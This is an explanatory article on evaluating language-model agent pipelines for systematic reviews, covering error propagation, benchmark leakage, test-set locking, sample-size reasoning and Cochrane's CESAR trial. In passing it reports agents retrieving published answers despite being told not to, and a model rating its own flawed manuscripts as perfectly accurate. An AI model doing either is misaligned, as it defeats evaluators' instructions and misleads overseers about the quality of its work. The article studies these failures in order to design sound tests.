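Automated review systems divide the work among several language-model agents. One turns the question into a protocol and search terms, others screen records, extract numbers and rate bias, and an ordinary program does the statistics. The agents pass their work to each other through shared files. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), for instance, uses a single table in which each row records every decision about one candidate paper and the reason for it.

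Each stage works only on the papers the previous stage kept, so a trial wrongly rejected at screening is missing from every later stage.

Suppose three trials test whether a drug prevents strokes. Reviewers pool the logarithms of risk ratios, so that halving and doubling a risk are equally far from no effect. The three log risk ratios are −0.30, −0.10 and −0.35, with standard errors of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.20. Weighting each by 1/SE² gives weights of 44.4, 69.4 and 25.0, which add up to 138.9. The pooled log risk ratio is

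(44.4 × −0.30 + 69.4 × −0.10 + 25.0 × −0.35) / 138.9 = −0.209,

and its standard error is 1/√138.9, or 0.085. Converted back, the risk ratio is 0.81, so the drug appears to lower the risk of stroke by 19%. This is fixed-effect pooling, which assumes that all three trials estimate the same effect.

| What enters the pool | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three trials | 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.96 |
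| Third trial missing | 0.84 | 0.70 to 1.01 |
| All three, plus an ineligible trial (log risk ratio 0.10, standard error 0.15) | 0.87 | 0.76 to 1.01 |

The third trial has only 18% of the weight, but without it the interval includes 1, so the result is no longer statistically significant. Wrongly including one trial can have the same effect.

The first two estimates are almost the same, and a careful statistician would draw much the same conclusion from both. But a system that writes "reduces the risk" when the interval excludes 1, and "no significant difference" when it doesn't, would change its conclusion because of one screening decision. The wider interval could also lead it to rate the evidence as less certain because of imprecision.

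Losses compound across the stages of a review, as they do between abstract and full-text screening. If a search finds 95% of the eligible trials, screening keeps 95% of those, and extraction gets complete data from 90% of the trials kept, about 81% of the eligible trials reach the pooled result.

### Errors traced into finished reports

*MetaRigor* (Xie and colleagues, November 2026) traced individual errors through the output of several systems. One error came from OpenHands CLI, the agent that entered the stroke trial's deaths in hospital as deaths at 90 days. The wrong figures were still in the supplementary table of its final report. The agent had also rated the risk of bias for deaths at 90 days, although the numbers it had extracted were for deaths in hospital.

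For another stroke trial, the *meta-pipe* system recorded that 58 patients in the treatment group had died or needed constant care at 90 days, when the correct number was 36. The wrong number went into the statistical calculations and then into the material for the manuscript.

A third system, Codex CLI, extracted only one of six studies for an outcome about recovery with little or no disability. As a result, the other five had no risk-of-bias ratings, there were too few studies to pool, and the system produced no complete certainty rating. Having no result for the outcome is in one sense worse than the wrong count, but readers can see that the result is missing. They couldn't tell from a finished table that 58 should have been 36.

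Errors can also enter after a correct calculation. In one test of certainty ratings, with some of MetaRigor's instructions removed, the model called a calculator eight times and got the right label each time. In four of those cases, it wrote a wrong label in its final answer instead. A system can avoid this by having the program write the result directly into the report.

Xie and colleagues also measured accuracy across whole reviews. MetaRigor limits what the model may decide and leaves calculations and formal rules to programs. On seven reviews, it correctly reported 1,539 of 2,133 facts (72%) and stated another 325 that were wrong. Its overall F1 was 77.01%, compared with 67.23% for the next best system, Codex CLI. Its F1 was 86.89% for extracted data but only about 64% each for risk of bias and certainty.

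The project used 102 published reviews, but 100 of them were used to test certainty ratings, and each of the other stages had between five and ten. The seven-review test also began at data extraction, with the right studies already supplied. Xie and colleagues explain that systems doing their own screening would end up with different sets of studies, which no single answer key would fit. That is a fair reason, but the 77% therefore leaves out searching and screening. In a separate test, MetaRigor's screening recovered complete material for 22 of 25 studies. If the same share were lost before extraction in the seven reviews, about 63% of the facts would be correct.

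Changing the model helped some stages and harmed others. The main tests of single stages after screening used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, agreement on overall risk of bias rose from 62.50% to 84.38%, though on only 32 results. In data extraction, recall fell from 87.18% to 68.72%, while precision rose from 85.43% to 93.06%. Terra delivered fewer results, and a larger share of them were correct, but the gain in precision doesn't make up for the lower recall if nobody looks for the missing results.

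### otto-SR and the 12 Cochrane reviews

In the best-known test on whole reviews, the otto-SR system updated an issue of Cochrane reviews, screening 146,276 citations for 12 reviews. Cao reports that it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and that the median number of studies it wrongly excluded per review was zero. When the team re-ran the main meta-analyses, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one.

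Changes in three of 12 reviews would matter a good deal to guideline writers. They are also plausible, because the original reviews averaged only about five studies each, and a few more trials can easily move a result across the threshold. Some of the 50 extra studies may have come out after the original searches, since the project updated the reviews as well as reproducing them.

But according to a revised abstract, two people reviewed every discrepancy, and the meta-analyses used screening and extraction output that had passed this review. The three changes therefore show what otto-SR can do with two human checkers, but not what would have happened if its output had gone straight into the statistics.

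The human review may have mattered most for removing ineligible studies. In its earlier screening test, otto-SR wrongly kept 2.1% of ineligible records. At that rate it would have kept about 3,070 ineligible records here, or 27 for every eligible study. The real number was probably lower, because many records from a broad search are easy to reject and papers without usable data would drop out at extraction. None of the published abstracts reports it.

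The claims about autonomy have also changed. Price (2025), in *Research Article (preprint)*, reproduces the first abstract, from June 2025. That abstract called otto-SR an "end-to-end" workflow and concluded that language models can "autonomously" conduct and update reviews with "superhuman performance". It didn't mention human verification. The revised abstract drops "autonomously" and "superhuman", and describes high performance on three tasks (screening, extraction and risk of bias) and the rapid reproduction and updating of existing reviews. A conference abstract that Cao presented in May 2026 still uses "superhuman" but not "autonomously". Like the first abstract, it doesn't mention the human verification.

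Justin Clark of Bond University objected to the first version because "it only does two of the big tasks of a review", according to Price's extract from *Nature* (2025). Clark noted that otto-SR didn't design the review, search for studies, assess risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The team has since tested risk-of-bias ratings, but the rest of the objection still applies to the tasks in the revised abstract. The objection also weakens the claim that otto-SR did about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days, since those work-years presumably include tasks it didn't do.

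Clark expected software to be able to add studies to existing reviews within a couple of years, and to produce reviews from scratch only later. In an update, people have already settled the question, criteria and outcomes, and the system can use the included studies as examples.

### Starting from a question

In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) describe a system that takes a question in plain English, writes its own protocol and produces a finished report. In July 2026 they asked it whether persuasive messages written by language models work better than those written by people, a question that a meta-analysis published in 2025 had already addressed. The run used GPT-5.4 mini, took about half an hour and cost around $1.50.

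AutoSynthesis found just 28 records, judged 19 eligible after reading the papers, and got usable numbers from eight. The human meta-analysis had seven studies, and AutoSynthesis included five of them. Its search missed one of the remaining two, and it couldn't get the PDF of the other. It also added three studies. One came out after the human team's search, and one was a preprint on a site the team hadn't searched. The third measured which messages people preferred rather than which persuaded them, and the human meta-analysis's lead author judged it irrelevant.

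Taherinezhad and colleagues also report a "corrected" recall of six out of seven, apparently by counting the study whose PDF was unavailable. That is reasonable for judging the agent's decisions, but the study is still missing for anyone who relies on the pooled result.

A search that returns 28 records is very small for a systematic review. The system used open sources and capped the records from each to limit cost, though users can raise the cap. A polished report can hide this limit. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M University library, says in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* that AI gives a "false sense that everything has been searched".

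The pooled results lead to different conclusions. Both use Hedges' *g*, a standardised difference with a correction for small samples.

| | Human meta-analysis | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled *g* | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |

The human team found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, while AutoSynthesis concluded that language models are more persuasive. Taherinezhad and colleagues nevertheless call the estimates similar, because the gap of 0.123 is within the tolerance of 0.20 that earlier research used to compare reanalyses. That tolerance is too generous for an effect this close to zero, since a program that always answered 0 would have missed the human estimate by only 0.02. The two confidence intervals overlap only between 0.059 and 0.093,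 and neither contains the other's estimate.

AutoSynthesis may not be the one that is wrong, since it had a newer study and language models may have become more persuasive since the human search. But different study lists can't explain the whole gap. For seven effect sizes that both teams calculated, the correlation between their results was only 0.69. Numbers taken from the same studies should agree much more closely, unless the two teams chose different outcomes or made errors.

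AutoSynthesis has an agent that checks each extracted number against its source paper, corrects errors and removes numbers it can't find. This should catch most invented figures. It is less likely to catch a real number taken from the wrong outcome, although a separate agent tries to select the relevant results.

Taherinezhad and colleagues don't regard the system as a replacement for expert reviewers, and they see updating existing meta-analyses as its most promising use. *MacAma*, another multi-agent system, is designed to have experts oversee decisions on eligibility, extraction and statistical interpretation. It also records a reason for each choice its agents make.

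### AutoAnalysis, a review in actual use

AutoAnalysis goes further than these demonstrations by producing a public meta-analysis that updates itself. It covers experiments on people working with generative AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues registered its criteria, search and main analyses in advance. The table shows the October 26, 2026 data release.

| Stage | Model | What remained |
|---|---|---|
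| Search | – | 15,495 records |
| Abstract screening | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2,403 papers |
| Full-text review | GPT-6 Astra | 420 papers |
| Data extraction | GPT-6 Astra | 1,955 effect sizes |

The search began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and 12 earlier reviews. At the start of each update, the system looks up every paper that cites an included paper or is cited by one. Newly included papers become starting points for the next round, so an error in one round can affect later ones. If the system wrongly rejects a paper, it doesn't follow that paper's citations and may never find studies connected to the collection only through that paper.

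Another weak point of the full-text stage is that the agent has to find a readable copy of each paper before it can decide. 1,983 papers were dropped at this stage, and Vaccaro and colleagues don't report how many were ineligible and how many were unavailable.

The authors checked the finished pipeline by reviewing a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check, but they published no error rates from it. They also had Claude Fable 5.1, from a different model family, re-examine another random sample of 30 papers per stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. The screening disagreements were over borderline cases, and the full-text disagreements were over papers Claude couldn't open. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extraction sample.

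These are good results, but samples of 30 can't rule out serious problems. The screening figure is especially weak evidence about missed studies. If the sample was drawn at random from all 15,495 records, about 25 of the 30 would have been rejections. Suppose that 1% of the 13,092 rejected records were eligible. The review would then be missing 131 papers, almost a third as many as it includes, but a check of 25 rejections would have a 78% chance of finding none of them.

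A perfect score on 30 papers is also compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten, or roughly 40 of the 420. The reported result covers only three kinds of number. It doesn't cover whether a higher score means better performance, which the extraction agent also records because lower is better for measures such as error rates. A mistake here turns an effect of 0.5 into −0.5, even if every mean and standard deviation is right.

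A second screening pass can flag many records that the first pass left out. In *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a recent scoping review of AI in heart imaging, an AI agent screened the titles of 1,415 records and selected 135. A later session with Claude Opus 5.5 went through the other 1,280 and flagged 125. The flagged records weren't necessarily eligible, but their number shows how much the first selection depended on a single pass.

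Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that agents can miss studies or misread designs, that early errors affect every later step, and that models from different families may make the same mistakes. They also say that agreement between two models doesn't establish accuracy, and they call for larger independent audits that include missed studies.

AutoAnalysis bases its main estimate, of how much people gain from working with AI, on 451 experiments, so scattered errors tend to cancel out. This gives it some protection that most medical reviews lack because they include fewer studies, such as a review of five trials. Leaving out the 49 experiments with outlying results lowered the estimate from 0.53 to 0.45, which is still a clear effect. Even in a large collection, errors that all go in the same direction don't average out, and comparisons between small subgroups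 of studies remain fragile.

### The written conclusion

A system can collect and pool the evidence correctly but still describe it wrongly. *MetaSyn*, a benchmark from June 2026, includes a test of the written conclusion. Xie and colleagues, who are not the team behind *MetaRigor*, built the benchmark from 422 meta-analyses in Nature Portfolio journals, including the 86 used in the search tests. They labelled each published conclusion positive, negative or mixed, counting null results as mixed, and compared it with the conclusion in the generated report.

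The direction matched in only 51% to 62% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 33% for random guessing among three labels. The reports covered 27% to 36% of the published key findings. Most of the systems worked from abstracts and, in the same benchmark's search results, listed at most about half of the right articles, so these scores reflect both missing evidence and poor interpretation.

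Better-organised reports did not necessarily include more of the evidence. GPT-Researcher, an agent that searches repeatedly, got the best score for organisation, 4.07 out of 5, but listed only 30.3% of the right articles. Simpler set-ups that wrote the report in one pass listed 41.5% to 51.2%, with organisation scores of 2.48 to 3.12. Xie and colleagues treat the organisation score as descriptive only, because it agreed less well with human ratings than the direction score did.

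A conclusion can also get the direction of an effect right but claim too much, which is less obvious. Suppose the paracetamol trials found that the drug reduced pain at two weeks in adults with recent back pain. A summary that says "paracetamol reduces back pain" turns this result into a general claim, because it switches to the present tense and omits the patient group and the time point. Recommending the drug would go further, since that also requires a judgement about its harms.

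*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. But all ten models are now out of date, and the test used summaries of existing texts, not conclusions that a model drew from its own meta-analysis.

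The more recent *MetaRigor* compared full manuscripts from four systems that all used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write. Two people scored ten manuscripts from each system on several criteria from 0 to 4, including how well the interpretation was calibrated to the evidence. On that criterion, MetaRigor scored 3.70, OpenHands CLI 3.50, and Codex CLI and *meta-pipe* 2.60 each. Since the model was the same, the instructions and checks around it made a difference of up to 1.1 points. When Xie and colleagues removed MetaRigor's explicit task limits, which specify what the model may judge and which facts it may use, its score fell to 2.90.

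Asking a model to approve the report is a doubtful safeguard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the *meta-pipe* manuscripts and gave them a perfect 4.00 for factual accuracy, while human reviewers gave them 2.70 and GPT-5.6 Luna gave them 2.50. A system that relied on its own model for the final check would have passed manuscripts that people thought needed correction.

### When the pooled estimate matches

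A pooled estimate depends on every earlier stage of the review, but it can match the published one even when the system has made mistakes, because two errors can cancel out. In the example with three trials, suppose the system misses the third trial and also enters the second trial's log risk ratio as −0.15 instead of −0.10. The pooled risk ratio is then 0.81 (confidence interval 0.68 to 0.98), while the correct result is 0.81 (0.69 to 0.96). Anyone comparing only these results would conclude that the system had reproduced the review.

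A single error can also leave the estimate almost unchanged. For example, comparing relative risks would not reveal that OpenHands CLI entered deaths in hospital for the stroke trial.

The *MetaSyn* results show a similar pattern for written conclusions. For all three models that wrote reports in one pass, replacing a general search program with one trained for the task raised the share of right articles in the final lists but lowered the share of reports with the right direction, in one case from 61.6% to 51.2%. Some of that drop may be chance, since the test covered 86 reviews. Still, the direction of a conclusion clearly isn't a reliable measure of how much of the evidence it is based on.

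A system may also get the right answer from memory, because its model's training data can include published meta-analyses and their conclusions. Taherinezhad and colleagues consider this a small risk for their pooled estimate, since a program calculates it from extracted numbers. Memory could still influence which studies a model keeps or how it interprets an unclear result.

Matches are more convincing when they occur across many reviews with different effects, because errors are unlikely to cancel out every time. Even then, they show only that the net error is usually small. A mismatch is also ambiguous. When otto-SR's data changed the statistical significance of three Cochrane results, the likely reason was that the new analyses had more studies. To check whether the steps were sound, someone has to compare the lists of included trials and the data taken from each trial.

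Errors that cancel out in one version of a review may not cancel out in the next. Suppose the system finds the missing third trial in a later update but still has the wrong number for the second trial. The risk ratio moves from 0.81 to 0.79, which is further from the correct value, even though the update fixed a mistake.

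## Designing a test that would show reliability

Locking the test set is a basic safeguard when testing a language model on review tasks. It means putting the test data aside until the prompt is final, so that nobody can fit the prompt to the answers. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (June 2026), Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies containing 440 tests of tasks such as screening and data extraction. Researchers reported locking the test set in only one of the 440 tests.

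Some researchers may have locked their data without mentioning it, but readers can't tell which ones. Other details were often missing too. On a scale from 0 to 1, Lai and colleagues gave the studies an average of 0.12 for information about the protocol and 0.30 for details of the model. In 64.8% of the tests, the researchers who ran them still claimed that a model had beaten some comparator. They claimed readiness for practical use in 47.5%, though nearly always with qualifications.

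### How answers leak into a test

Leakage happens when the test answers influence the model or its prompt before the test. This can easily happen during prompt tuning, when a researcher tries a prompt on a few hundred abstracts, looks at which eligible studies the model missed, rewrites the prompt and tries again on the same abstracts.

Suppose 20 prompts would each find 90% of eligible studies in the long run, and a researcher tries them all on the same 50 eligible studies. If their misses are independent, the best of the 20 will find about 97% of the 50 on average, by luck, but it will still find only 90% on new reviews. Prompts for the same model tend to miss the same studies, so the overestimate is usually smaller in practice, but it always makes the model look better.

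RAISE is guidance on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis, written by more than 30 people from organisations in the field. Two of them, Thomas and Hair, call for one set of data for developing a prompt and another for evaluating it in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. Cochrane quotes the reason from the guidance: "Writing prompts for a language model is building an AI tool." Ideally the two sets come from different reviews, because two halves of one review share the same criteria and unwritten rules. A team that plans to tune its prompt on 200 labelled records from every new review can test that procedure too, as long as it locks the prompt before scoring the remaining records.

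Leakage through training data is harder to rule out. Cochrane reviews publish their included studies, extracted numbers and risk-of-bias ratings, so a model trained on them may remember some of the answers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 on 536 papers but could not check whether the models had been trained on them, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training documents. The paper argues that memory probably wasn't the main reason for the scores, since the models did worst on the fields where memory would help least. But the same pattern would appear if memory had raised the scores on all the other fields.

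Comparing older and newer documents seems a better check, but the two groups have to be equally difficult. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) reports that GPT-5 extracted data from 27 news articles published after its training ended with 86.7% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the full set. The paper concludes that earlier exposure did not inflate its results, but notes that the newer articles were more uniform and easier to read, so they could have hidden a real drop in accuracy.

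A model can often guess a study's finding without having seen it. In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after its cutoff, without the papers or any data. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet it got the direction and statistical significance right for 83% of those that weren't null. A model that guesses this well could match many published conclusions without reading the trials.

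Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 25 tasks that require an agent to find public data and reproduce a published result. To check whether models could pass without the data, they ran every task twice, once with data and tools and once with neither. They had used GPT-6 Sol to rank the most predictable candidate findings lower, but eight models still passed 24% to 51% of the tasks without data, compared with 56% to 95% with it. A test of evidence synthesis could use the same control by giving the model only a review's question and asking for the review's conclusion or list of included trials.

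Agents with web access can also look the answer up. Li and colleagues describe SciConBench, a benchmark that uses 268 systematic reviews published after the models' cutoffs. Its developers found that agents retrieved the published conclusion "even when instructed not to". Blocking the target review isn't enough, because later papers cite it and repeat its findings. In *BioStudyBench*, the search tools return only records dated before the cutoff and recheck each date, because databases often record the wrong one.

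### The claim and the reviews to test it on

"The model can screen abstracts" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that a particular version of a model, run once with a prompt written by the review team and with nobody checking its decisions, keeps at least 95% of eligible trials in Cochrane reviews of drug treatments. Each part of that claim sets a condition the test must meet. For example, a test that uses prompts written by the model's developer doesn't support the claim if ordinary review teams will write their own. Cochrane raised this concern about tools that leave prompt-writing to the user, since published results for those tools might not carry over to authors with no experience of writing prompts.

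A reliability claim about one step of a review also doesn't extend to the next. The RAISE guidance requires a separate assessment of each AI system in a review platform, so good screening results are not evidence that the same platform extracts data reliably. If several steps run in sequence without human checks, the whole sequence needs its own test.

The reviews should be newer than the model, and checking this takes more than comparing two dates. Li's team dated each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere and excluded 95 candidates because an earlier preprint existed. They warn that a developer's stated cutoff doesn't prove that a model never saw later material, since some may enter in later stages of training. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't help either. In research that Li and colleagues cite, models given this instruction still used later knowledge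 and recalled values they had memorised.

The individual trials can predate the model's training cutoff. In real use, a model's training data will also include many of the trials it screens, so testing it on such trials is fair. But the training data must not include the reviewers' decisions about those trials. Updates of existing reviews are therefore awkward to use, because the training data may contain the previous version and its list of included trials. Researchers can address this by scoring the newly found trials separately.

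The safest approach is a study within a review, where the model is run while people are still working on the review, before any answers exist. A fixed collection of recent reviews needs fewer resources but soon goes out of date. *BioStudyBench* takes its tasks from papers published between July and September 2026, so they won't be new to models whose training data extends past September.

### An answer key that neither side wrote

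Published reviews are a convenient reference standard, but the original reviewers score perfectly against them by definition. Suppose 100 trials are eligible for a review and the reviewers found 92 of them. A model finds 95 of the 100, including six of the eight that the reviewers missed. Measured against the published list, the reviewers' sensitivity is 100% and the model's is 97% (89 of 92), and the model's six extra trials count as false positives. Measured against all 100 eligible trials, the model's sensitivity is 95% and the reviewers' is 92%.

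To avoid this, the researchers can collect every record that either the people or the model kept, remove any sign of who kept it, and ask experienced adjudicators whether it is eligible. Hiding the source matters because an adjudicator who expects a model to be careless may look harder for reasons to reject its choices. The adjudicators also need to read a random sample of the records that both the people and the model rejected. Otherwise, a trial that everyone missed never enters the reference standard, and all the sensitivities are overestimated.

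A reference standard built with a model's help can favour that model and others like it. In the review behind *SciLitBench*, a combination of models chose which of the 40,981 unlabelled records people would check, and the benchmark treats nearly all the rest as ineligible. A new model that finds an eligible paper among those will lose points. Zabaleta and Lin relabelled 250 abstracts from the hand-labelled set 8 to 12 weeks later and got the same answer for 99.6% of them. They describe this as a check on the annotators' consistency, not as independent validation, because someone who misreads a criterion once will probably misread it the same way weeks later.

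For data extraction, adjudicators can look at the two answers in random order beside the original paper. Trained experts often disagree about risk of bias, so those answers need to come from several teams.

### A real human team

The human comparison group should work as a careful review team normally does, with two people screening independently and discussing their disagreements. The otto-SR screening comparison is hard to interpret largely because its human group missed so many eligible studies. The people and the model should also assess the same records with the same instructions, and both should be scored against the same adjudicated answers.

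Review teams may not want to do the extra work. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* describes a randomised trial of an older tool, RobotReviewer, in two real reviews. The researchers had planned to compare the tool with fully manual work, but neither review leader was interested in the manual option. The trial instead compared two ways of using RobotReviewer, so it couldn't show whether either was better than working without it.

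### Repeated runs and frozen versions

A model can give different answers to the same request, so a test should repeat each request several times. Thomas's questions for evaluators in *Critiquing and evaluating this new generation of LLM-based evidence synthesis tools* include whether results are the same each time and whether small changes in the input change the output substantially. Repeating the same prompt answers only the first question. To answer the second, researchers might reorder the inclusion criteria or reword them without changing their meaning.

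Running the model ten times on 20 eligible studies still tests it on only 20 studies. If it misapplies a criterion, it will probably reject the same trial ten times, and counting those as ten results makes the estimate look far more precise than it is. Repeat runs show how much a single run can vary. A review team will normally run the model once, so the worst of the ten runs matters as much as the average.

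The model must also stay the same throughout the test. Zabaleta and Lin point out that a company can change a hosted model's weights, safety layers or supporting software in ways users can't see. They used open-weight models because researchers can store and rerun them. With a hosted model, researchers can at least record the exact version and dates, and repeat a small set of requests at the end to see whether the answers have changed.

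Freezing the model version makes the result clear, but the model may be out of date before the test is finished. Researchers should repeat the test on each new version, preferably with even newer reviews.

### Errors that matter, judged by outsiders

A simple error count gives a misspelt author name the same weight as a standard error entered as a standard deviation. Gartlehner separates major errors from moderate errors, which don't lead to a wrong conclusion, and from inconsequential differences, which most likely wouldn't affect how anyone reads the data.

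A mistake that could change the conclusion of a review of three trials may have no effect on the conclusion of a review of fifty. A test should therefore also run each meta-analysis twice, once with the model's data and once with the adjudicated data, and compare the estimates, confidence intervals and certainty ratings. This takes little time once the reference standard exists.

People with no stake in the model should hold the test answers and do the analysis. A developer who runs the test can choose favourable reviews, try several prompts, or leave a poor result unpublished, often without meaning to mislead. Registering the claim, the reviews and the pass mark in advance limits these choices, and an outside team limits them further.

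### How many eligible studies a test needs

If a model finds every eligible study in a test, the result is more convincing with 59 studies than with 10. If the model's true sensitivity were only 95%, its chance of finding all of *n* independent studies would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 studies and 4.9% for 59. A test therefore needs at least 59 eligible studies for a perfect result to show, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity is above 95%.

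The same reasoning gives an upper limit on any error rate when a test finds no errors. For *n* items, the limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. With no major errors in 120 extracted items, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%. That is close to the rate in Gartlehner's study within reviews, both for people working alone and for people checking Claude's extraction.

These are minimum numbers, and good models will often fail tests this small. A model with a true sensitivity of 99% has only a 55% chance of finding all 59 studies. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer but requires more studies:

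| Misses allowed | Eligible studies needed | Chance that a 99% model passes | Chance that a 97% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 17% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 23% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 28% |
| 5 | 208 | 98% | 41% |

In every row, passing the test gives the same assurance that a model's sensitivity is above 95%. The model with 97% sensitivity meets that standard, but it would fail more often than not even with 208 eligible studies. A team planning a test therefore needs a rough estimate of the model's likely sensitivity as well as a minimum standard.

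The calculations also assume that errors are independent, which they rarely are within a review. If a model misreads "adults" as excluding people over 65, it may reject every trial in older patients. The usual correction divides the number of studies by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of eligible studies per review and ρ measures how strongly results within a review are correlated. With 20 eligible studies in each of three reviews and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 60 studies give about as much information as 21 independent ones. Spreading the same number of studies across more reviews usually makes a test more informative.

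Clustering is an even bigger problem in data extraction. The forms in Gartlehner's study within reviews had about 148 items per paper, so 120 items could all come from one paper. An error-free form for one paper shows very little about how the model would handle the next. A convincing test needs items from many trials and should concentrate on the outcome numbers, where mistakes do the most harm.

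### As good as people, within a margin

The claim may instead be that a model is no worse than a human team. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to support this, though researchers sometimes use it that way, because a small test will often miss a real difference. Suppose two people find all 20 eligible studies and a model finds 17. A standard significance test on the three disagreements gives a *p*-value of 0.25, which isn't significant, even though the model missed 15% of the eligible studies.

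A non-inferiority test presumes that the model is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise. Before the test, the researchers choose the largest loss in performance they would accept, called the margin. The model passes only if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a loss larger than the margin. With a margin of 3 percentage points, a model that scored 1 point worse would pass if the interval extended to a loss of 2.5 points, but a model that scored no worse would fail if the interval extended to a loss of 6 points.

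When both methods assess the same eligible studies, the number needed is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *M*²,

where *d* is the share of eligible studies that only one of the two methods finds and *M* is the margin. The constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing if the two methods are equally good. If each misses 3% of studies independently, *d* is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%. A margin of 3 points then requires about 400 eligible studies, and a margin of 5 points requires about 144.

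Even a 3-point margin is generous. If the human pair misses 3% of eligible studies, a model that misses almost 6% could count as non-inferior despite missing nearly twice as many. Each new model also needs to be compared with people. If researchers instead compare it with the previous model and allow a 3-point loss each time, three replacements could lower sensitivity by nearly 9 points without any model failing the test.

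### CESAR

The most ambitious independent test under way is CESAR, Cochrane's comparison of human-only, semi-automated and fully automated work. Gartlehner leads it, and Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust fund it. Its design comes from adaptive platform trials, which doctors used during the pandemic to compare several Covid treatments with one shared control group. They dropped treatments that did badly and added new ones without restarting the trial. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools, and the control is the usual work of two independent researchers.

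The study uses 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews and covers three tasks: abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. Block randomisation, which keeps the groups balanced in size, assigns the tools to the reviews. The researchers run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see how much its recall varies. That schedule will detect random variation but not changes a company makes to its model over several months.

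CESAR also measures the time from the start of a task to a verified result, how easy the tools are to use, and how errors affect meta-analyses and certainty ratings. Cochrane describes it as the first study that aims to quantify the effect of AI errors on a review's findings. With so few reviews, the estimate will be imprecise. If the conclusions changed in none of 15 reviews, the true rate could still be as high as 18%.

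Cochrane received 48 proposals from developers, and 18 passed an initial check for coverage, maturity and cost. Members of its AI Methods Group considered the nine highest-scoring tools and removed two that had no public evaluation. They ranked the other seven and chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. otto-SR was among the nine but not chosen. Cochrane acknowledges that the selection relied on information from the developers. The selection also excluded tools that carry out several tasks without human oversight. CESAR can therefore show how well a tool does one step unattended, but not how well it would run a whole review.

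Gartlehner's one declared institutional interest is that RTI International, a research institute where he also works, partners with Nested Knowledge and bought a stake in the company in 2024. He reports no personal interest in either tool. Cochrane pays the developers a small contribution under a formal contract and states that selection is not an endorsement. Thresholds set in advance reduce the room for bias, and so would adjudicators who don't know which tool produced an answer.

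Gartlehner's protocol appeared in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in August 2026, and its abstract matches his April slides on the three tasks, the human control group and the adaptive design. An introduction on the Stockholm Environment Institute's website also lists risk-of-bias assessment, which the abstract doesn't include. Cochrane had planned interim analyses for mid-2026. In September, Cochrane (2026) still expected findings later in the year. The University for Continuing Education Krems lists November 30 as the project's end date. No interim results appear to have come out by early December.

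### Where the thresholds come from

There is no agreed standard for how accurate an AI tool should be, so the CESAR team based some of its thresholds on what people expect. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) surveyed 92 people with an interest or experience in the field during June and early July 2025. Typical answers for recall in AI-assisted screening ranged from 85% to 92.5%, depending on the type of review and how confident the respondent wanted to be in the result. The typical answer was 95% for data extraction and 90% for risk of bias.

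The survey was open to anyone interested, and some respondents were unsure what precision and recall meant in context, so the figures are a rough guide at best. Respondents supported AI as long as its errors didn't affect a review's findings. A recall figure can't guarantee that, because missing 10% of the trials might not change the result of a large review but might reverse that of a small one.

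The CESAR team turned the range of expectations into two limits. The lower limit is the 25th percentile, which three quarters of respondents would want a tool to exceed. The upper limit is the 75th percentile. The team also drew on Gartlehner's earlier study within reviews and on expert advice. A tool leaves the study if it crosses either limit:

| Measure | Drop the tool if its estimate is | Or if its upper 95% confidence limit is |
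|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Full-text screening specificity | below 50% | below 60% |
| Data extraction sensitivity | below 90% | below 98% |
| Major errors in data extraction | above 3% | above 2.5% |

CESAR's 90% sensitivity limit for data extraction may be unrealistic. If CESAR measures sensitivity in the same way as Gartlehner's earlier study of data extraction, both methods in that study would fail the limit, including the human-only method that CESAR treats as the standard. The 80% limit for screening, by contrast, is below what a single human screener achieved in Gartlehner's randomised trial.

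The row for major errors is also ambiguous. Gartlehner explains the rule as using the most favourable value compatible with the data, which is the upper confidence limit for sensitivity but the lower limit for errors. If a tool makes 4 major errors in 300 items, its error rate is 1.3%, with an interval from 0.5% to 3.4%. Read literally, the rule uses the upper limit and excludes this tool, although its estimated error rate is half that of people working alone. The tool would be kept if the rule used the most favourable value.

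### Surviving is not the same as passing

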